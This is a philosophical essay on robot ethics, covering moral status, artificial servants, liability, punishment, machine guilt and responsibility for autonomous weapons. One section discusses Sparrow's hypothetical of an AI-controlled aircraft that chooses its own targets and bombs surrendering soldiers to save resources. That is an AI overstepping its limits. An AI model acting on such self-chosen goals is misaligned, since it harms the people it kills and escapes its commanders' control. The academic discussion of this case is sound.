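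People who base moral status on a being's inner life often treat moral patients and moral agents separately. In Navon's summary of their view, a patient must be sentient, while an agent must meet the more demanding requirement of being able to think about its own thoughts. A robot that was aware of its own thoughts but never suffered or enjoyed anything would be a difficult case for them.

Others argue that a robot that is a moral agent is therefore also a moral patient. Sullins holds that robots meeting the three conditions would also have moral rights. *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* concludes that people would have the same obligations to autonomous machines as to any other agent. According to Sentience Institute's *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities Appendix*, the philosopher Christopher Wareham argues that an artificial agent capable of reflective self-control has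 the same moral status as a person.

If they are right, the duties would be rather different from those people owe to animals. Nobody could be cruel to a robot that can't suffer. But if someone promised to deliver a part and the robot planned around it, breaking the promise might wrong the robot much as it would wrong a colleague. It is hard to say whether this would really be a wrong, since the robot wouldn't mind. People can wrong someone who never finds out, for example by betraying a secret, so minding at the time isn't always necessary, but the person betrayed is still capable of minding, which this robot is not.

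People's ordinary intuitions seem to favor the view that a person must be able to feel. Sentience Institute summarizes a study by Akechi and colleagues (2018) in which 33 autistic and 45 non-autistic participants judged how much agency and experience various beings had. Both groups gave robots more agency than dogs or human infants, but hardly more experience than rocks. Blame was associated with agency and moral consideration with experience. Many people would probably be ready to blame Abney's emotionless robot before they felt they owed it anything, though their intuitions could be wrong.

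Robert Sparrow's chapter in the 2012 volume includes a test of personhood that doesn't depend on agency. Under his "Turing Triage Test", a machine is a person when letting it die would pose the same moral dilemma as letting a human being die. A baby passes easily, but an emotionless robot might not, even if it reasoned better than the doctor choosing between patients. The test is a good way to show what full moral standing means, but it doesn't identify which capacities ought to produce the dilemma.

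### Artificial people as servants

Petersen, who thinks that artificial people are possible, argues in the same volume that making them to serve humans need not be wrong. He contrasts this with the view that robots could never matter morally but that people should, for the people's own sake, treat them as if they did. Navon makes a proposal of this type, that an owner should be considerate to a mindless robot because callousness would damage the owner's character, as Kant thought cruelty to a dog would. Petersen also rejects the view that, because robots could matter as much as humans do, having them do menial work would be a new form of slavery.

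Petersen asks readers to imagine a "Person-o-Matic", a machine that can make a person to almost any specification. It can build one from plastic and metal, or assemble human-like DNA and grow one in an artificial womb. He sees no reason why the material should determine whether the result is a person, and Abney and Veruggio say much the same about the robotic brain.

The operator could then order a person who likes doing laundry. She would be doing what she most wanted to do, whereas a slave works against his will, or at least regardless of it. The order would not deprive her of another life, since she would not have existed without it. Humans did not choose their basic desires either. Their taste for sugar and sex evolved, and they do not usually think this makes them slaves.

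Petersen himself was uneasy about it. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of *Robot Ethics* quotes him admitting that he sometimes can't shake the feeling that there is "something ethically fishy here" and does not know whether the feeling is irrational or the start of a better objection.

According to Sentience Institute's summary, Bartek Chomanski argued in 2019 that it is unethical to create artificial agents with human-level intelligence and program them to be obedient servants, because their creators can't help showing an attitude close to the vice of manipulativeness. The argument does not depend on the consequences, so it applies even if the servant is perfectly happy and everyone is better off for having her.

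This is a stronger objection than the comparison with slavery, since Petersen can't answer it by pointing out that the servant enjoys her work. He could reply that parents also shape their children's desires. But a parent who brings up a daughter to love the piano usually does it at least partly for her sake. One who brings her up to love cleaning the parent's house, to save on a cleaner, seems manipulative, even if she grows up happy. Petersen's comparison with evolved desires doesn't help him either, because evolution has no purposes and so can't manipulate anyone.

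Chomanski's objection would not apply to the military robots of the 2008 report, which were nowhere near human-level intelligence. It would apply if their successors became persons and armies still built them to obey. That would be awkward for Abney and his co-authors, because the objection appeals to virtue and they preferred virtue ethics as an approach to robots.

In the epilogue, Abney and Veruggio reserve full moral agency for robots that choose their morality rather than slavishly follow one. A robot servant whose program left it unable to refuse the laundry would not be a full moral agent, and it probably would not be a person in Abney's sense. A robot that loved laundry but could give it up would have a better claim to personhood. It would also be a less reliable servant, and its owner would have to accept that it might leave.

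## Responsibility, punishment and legal personhood

No robot in use in 2008 came close to being a person, so Lin and colleagues begin their legal discussion by treating robots as ordinary products, like toasters or cars. They expect most real disputes about robots to be product disputes, even if these are not the most philosophically interesting.

### Robots as products

In Anglo-American law, civil courts make wrongdoers compensate their victims, while criminal courts punish wrongdoers on behalf of society. Both can handle some cases involving robots without deciding whether the robot is an agent. If a toy robot fires small plastic missiles and several children choke on them, the parents will sue the manufacturer. If someone hides a bomb in a robot and the bomb kills people in the street, the state will prosecute the bomber.

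The parents would have to show that the manufacturer was negligent. One form of negligence is a failure to warn customers of a danger the company knew about. A label about choking might have protected it. The other form is a failure to take proper care, where the company can't be shown to have known of the danger but should have foreseen it. This is harder to prove, and lawyers often bring in experts to testify that the risk was obvious. The usual defense is that the company did what other manufacturers do. That is not very reassuring in a new industry, where every company may be careless in the same way. Lin and colleagues want robot makers to agree on proper standards.

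Courts can also divide responsibility into shares. Suppose that a delivery robot knocks down a pedestrian at dusk and causes $100,000 of harm. Its camera was faulty, its recognition algorithm was bad at detecting people in dark clothes, and its owner had ignored a warning not to use it in poor light. A court might assign 20% to the camera maker, 50% to the software company and 30% to the owner. The software company would then owe $50,000. If it were bankrupt, the pedestrian might lose that half, but many jurisdictions have joint and several liability, which generally lets a victim collect the full amount from any responsible party.

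The robot hit the pedestrian, but it has no share of the responsibility. The shares depend on more than causation. If the accident required all three faults, each was equally necessary, so the court has to judge who was more careless.

Robots that learn may come to act in ways that go beyond their design, which makes it harder to say what a manufacturer should have foreseen. Lin and colleagues consider this a deep problem. But a manufacturer can foresee that a learning robot will sometimes do something unexpected, even if it can't foresee what, so selling one without a reliable way to stop it could itself be negligent. Lin and colleagues add that a court may find that users knowingly accepted the risk, though that defense wouldn't work against an injured pedestrian who never chose to use the robot.

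### Quasi-persons and agents

The authors expect the law to treat some robots as quasi-persons, with only part of a person's rights and duties, well before it treats any robot as a full person. Their main reason is that the law already treats some human beings this way. Children can't sign contracts except through a parent or guardian, yet killing a child is murder. People with permanent mental impairments are in a similar position. Even an ordinary adult can have diminished responsibility for a particular act, for example after someone has secretly drugged him.

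These cases show that legal status can come in parts, but they are a poor guide to which parts a robot would get. A child has fewer duties and more protection than an adult. A robot would probably get something closer to the reverse, such as the power to make purchases for its owner but no protection for its own sake.

Lin and colleagues also compare robots to legal agents, who act on behalf of a principal. When an athlete's agent signs a contract, it binds the athlete unless she can prove misconduct by the agent. Likewise, a person who lets a robot act for them would be responsible for what it does. They suggest a law that makes this responsibility explicit, as long as it doesn't frighten people out of owning robots or protect manufacturers from the consequences of poor design.

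The comparison with a sports agent is least helpful when the agent misbehaves. An athlete can sue a dishonest agent, but a robot has no money to pay damages. Legislators could let the robot hold assets or make its owner buy insurance, and neither would require deciding whether the robot is a moral agent. A sports agent is also a full person, so the comparison shows how responsibility can pass from one party to another, but not that a robot would be partly a person.

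### The case against punishing robots

Lin and colleagues see two problems with applying criminal law to robots. Only a moral agent can commit a crime, and it is unclear how anyone could punish a robot. They connect these problems by arguing that each traditional purpose of punishment presupposes a moral agent. Retribution settles a wrongdoer's debt to society, but if no moral agent caused the harm, it was an accident and nobody owes a debt. Reform improves someone's moral character, whereas changing a machine that has no character is only a repair. Deterrence works when other agents recognize that they face a similar choice and decide differently because of what happened to the wrongdoer.

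Physical punishment also relies on human desires and fears. Prison is a punishment because people want to move freely, and execution because they want to live. A robot may want neither. If an army destroyed a robot that had killed a civilian, it would be preventing further harm, as the authorities do when they put down a dangerous dog.

The argument is strongest for retribution. The authors concede that machine learning might achieve some of what reform and deterrence do. If one robot made a fatal mistake and its whole fleet learned from the record, the other robots would avoid the mistake, which is most of what people want from deterrence. Denying that this is deterrence because the robots aren't moral agents makes the conclusion depend on how one defines "deterrence".

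Corporations are a counterexample, which Lin and colleagues discuss. An English Lord Chancellor supposedly complained that corporations have "no soul to damn and no body to kick", yet courts convict them of fraud and environmental crimes, and can fine them and, in some cases, break them up. Lin and colleagues think that fines work because corporations exist to make money. Robots have many different purposes, and a court may have no easy or fair way to frustrate those purposes.

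The law can punish corporations even though they don't suffer, but a fine changes a company's behavior because the people who own and run it don't want to lose money. A robot contains no such people. Fining it would influence whoever paid the fine, probably its owner, and the court could have fined the owner directly.

The authors take their test case from the legal scholar Lawrence Solum, who in 1992 imagined an AI managing a trust. By their account, he concluded that an AI could in principle become a legal person, but that it isn't clear how anyone would know when one had. A court would have to decide whether the AI could stand trial itself or was only a proxy for someone else. Solum thought this would depend on whether the AI was a moral agent and whether the court could punish it, for example by fining or imprisoning it for mismanaging the trust.

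A trustee probably doesn't need to be punishable. When a human trustee loses money through carelessness, the beneficiaries usually want compensation, which is a matter for civil law. An AI trustee with enough insurance could compensate them, even if punishment meant nothing to it. Punishment would matter more if the AI stole from the trust. Lin and colleagues carefully separate compensation from punishment, so they could have said that an AI might be a legal person in civil law long before it could be a criminal defendant.

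### Whether a responsible being must be punishable

Lin and colleagues write that moral agency "must serve the role of being the subject who is punished". This seems to make being punishable part of being a moral agent. The alternative is that people may punish agents because they are already responsible.

Human cases suggest that responsibility requires neither actual punishment nor fear of it. A murderer who dies before anyone catches him was still responsible for the murder, and so was a fanatic who fears neither prison nor death. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, avoids these counterexamples by requiring only that people can imagine punishing the being, and they can easily imagine the dead murderer or the fanatic suffering.

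Sparrow thinks even this is a demanding condition for a robot. He considers docking its wages, restraining it, giving it electric shocks through its damage sensors and destroying it. None of these would be punishment unless the robot suffered and its suffering mattered morally. People would also have to feel that they had seriously wronged the robot if it turned out to be innocent. A robot like that would be a full moral person, and armies would gain nothing morally by sending it to die instead of a human soldier.

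Sparrow says that a responsible being is a fit target for blame and "consequently" for punishment. Even if punishability is only a consequence of responsibility, a being that isn't punishable isn't responsible, provided the consequence always holds. But the only uncontroversial examples of moral agents are humans, who can suffer, so these examples can't show whether a responsible being that couldn't suffer would also have to be punishable.

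### Machine guilt

Zac Cogley argues in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* that robots could deserve blame without suffering. Any robot that has to tell combatants from civilians will sometimes get it wrong, and will need a way to correct itself when people criticize it. Cogley calls this mechanism "machine guilt", and it wouldn't have to be painful. It would represent that the robot had done wrong and how serious the wrong was, which would cause the robot to change how it evaluated similar actions.

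On this account, blame has at least two functions: to mark an action as wrong and to ask the wrongdoer to acknowledge the wrong. A robot with machine guilt could acknowledge its fault and report that it was changing, so blaming it would not be pointless. Cogley concedes that an act that doesn't harm a robot may not strictly count as punishment. But disabling a robot to express condemnation might educate other robots and restore public trust. If those are the real reasons for punishing people, the robot's lack of suffering is an advantage.

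People might accept this more readily than Sparrow expects. Cogley cites an experiment by Kahn and colleagues (2012), in which a robot called Robovie wrongly told participants that they had lost a game. Afterward, 65% of them held Robovie at least somewhat accountable, while none held a vending machine accountable. The experimenters were secretly controlling Robovie, so the result shows both that people readily blame a robot and that they can easily be mistaken about whether it deserves blame.

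The larger difficulty is that machine guilt may be too easy to build. An image classifier can learn from corrections that count some errors as worse than others, and engineers could add a message admitting each mistake, but hardly anyone would think the classifier deserved blame. Cogley could require it to recognize its errors as *moral* errors, but Sparrow's supporters doubt that a machine without feelings can do that. Cogley also admits that engineers could design robots to correct themselves as soon as someone told them they had done wrong. Such robots would not need punishment to improve, though punishing them might still reassure the public.

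### Rule-abiding robots

In *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, Gogoshin (2021) sets a lower standard that doesn't require guilt. Gogoshin starts from the philosopher P. F. Strawson's idea that an agent is responsible if it is a fitting target of attitudes such as resentment and gratitude. Gogoshin argues that people mostly form these attitudes in response to behavior, because nobody can see other people's motives. Someone who helps a stranger to impress bystanders usually gets the same praise as someone who helps out of kindness.

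The attitudes also mostly train behavior. Suppose a man breaks a promise to help a friend move because he wants to watch the end of a match. His friend's resentment gives him a reason to keep promises in future because resentment is unpleasant, but breaking the promise would have been wrong even if his friend had never found out. Gogoshin concludes that being responsible requires only the capacity to follow moral norms reliably. A robot with that capacity would be a responsible member of the moral community, but it wouldn't thereby get the rights that people have because they can feel.

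Gogoshin accepts that there might be no point in blaming a robot, even for a mass killing, but draws on the philosopher Angela Smith to argue that the conditions for being responsible differ from the conditions for appropriate blame. If this is right, a robot could be responsible even if no one could sensibly punish it.

The distinction is good, but the standard is too low. People often can't see motives, but they care about them a great deal and change their minds when they learn more. They respond very differently to a driver who runs someone over by accident than to one who meant to do it. Gogoshin says that people inquire into motives mainly after wrongdoing, but that is when responsibility for a weapon matters.

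Gogoshin also holds that adults who consistently break moral norms lack the capacity to follow them, and so are not responsible. That would excuse a career criminal because he had committed so many crimes. Abney and Veruggio would reject this standard for robots too, since they reserve full moral agency for a robot that freely chooses its moral code.

### Who is responsible for an autonomous weapon

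Sparrow's case against military robots starts with an imagined aircraft, controlled by an advanced AI, that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who are trying to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned, and the aircraft has reasons for what it does, perhaps having calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources.

Sparrow thinks it would be unfair to blame the programmers, who may have warned the army that the aircraft could choose the wrong targets. Once the aircraft has learned from experience, they can't control it any more than parents can control their grown children. He thinks it would also be unfair to blame the commander, whose orders don't determine which targets the aircraft picks. Blaming the commander would be fair if the aircraft were like artillery, which sometimes misses. Nobody can punish the machine, either. Sparrow holds that the least an army owes its enemies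 is that someone takes responsibility for killing them, so it shouldn't use such weapons. He compares them to child soldiers, who have too much autonomy for their commanders to control them fully but not enough to be responsible themselves.

Lin and colleagues reply that the commander is responsible for what an obedient robot does, except when the cause is deliberate misprogramming or a manufacturing fault that he didn't know about. The programmer or manufacturer is then to blame. This reply doesn't cover a robot that can choose its own goals, so it leaves the hardest version of Sparrow's case unsolved. For obedient robots, it depends on the commander accepting the risk by deploying them. That is reasonable if he understood the risk and could have refused, but much less so if his superiors ordered him to use the robot and told him it was safe.

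In his 2015 review of the *Routledge Handbook of Ethics and War*, Jonathan Parry lists Abney's solo chapter, *Autonomous Robots and the Future of Just War Theory*, among those on the morality of unmanned or autonomous weapons, but doesn't describe its argument. The clearest evidence of how Abney answers Sparrow is therefore the reply he gave with his co-authors in 2008.

Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, use Sparrow's own comparison with child soldiers against him. The Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children, and its leader, Joseph Kony, is plainly responsible for the killings they carried out. Giving a weapon to someone who isn't competent to use it is negligent, just as letting a learner drive alone is. Simpson and Müller admit that there are real gaps in responsibility. When two ten-year-old boys murdered the toddler James Bulger in 1993, their parents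 presumably couldn't have foreseen it, so perhaps nobody was fully responsible. But nobody had armed those boys and sent them out to kill, whereas an army does arm an autonomous weapon and send it out to kill. This seems a better answer than saying that the robot is obedient, because it works even if the robot disobeys.

Simpson and Müller also argue that some deaths may be nobody's fault. Engineers build a bridge to withstand certain conditions, and if it collapses in the kind of rain that comes once in 300 years, they may have done nothing wrong. Similarly, a robot might sometimes kill a civilian even though everyone had met the required standard of reliability. Simpson and Müller say such robots should be used only if they put civilians at less risk than an all-human army would and that risk is as low as is technically feasible.

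One could object that only one side benefits fully, since its soldiers stay at home while enemy civilians still face some danger. Simpson and Müller reply with an example in which 20 million people each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so about 40 will die. A policy that removed the risk for half of them and halved it for the rest would reduce the expected deaths to 10. The benefits would be unequal, but everyone would be safer. Enemy civilians would have a similar reason to accept the robots if the robots were safer, which is disputed.

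Cogley objects that the same reasoning would apply to well-trained human soldiers. If a battalion put civilians at less risk than any before it, and one of its soldiers committed a war crime, people would still ask whether she was to blame. Simpson and Müller can reply that their reliability standard is meant for machines whose goals programmers have fixed, and that a soldier chooses her own. But then, if Sparrow's aircraft can revise its goals, the bridge comparison doesn't cover it, and Simpson and Müller have to rely on the argument about child soldiers.

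Simpson and Müller's account also improves on the 2008 one by dividing responsibility for a war crime among regulators, engineers, commanders and politicians, much as a civil court would after an accident with a delivery robot. The 2008 account places nearly all the blame on the commander. If regulators had approved Sparrow's aircraft without testing how it treated surrendering soldiers, much of the blame would be theirs, and the officer who launched it might deserve very little.
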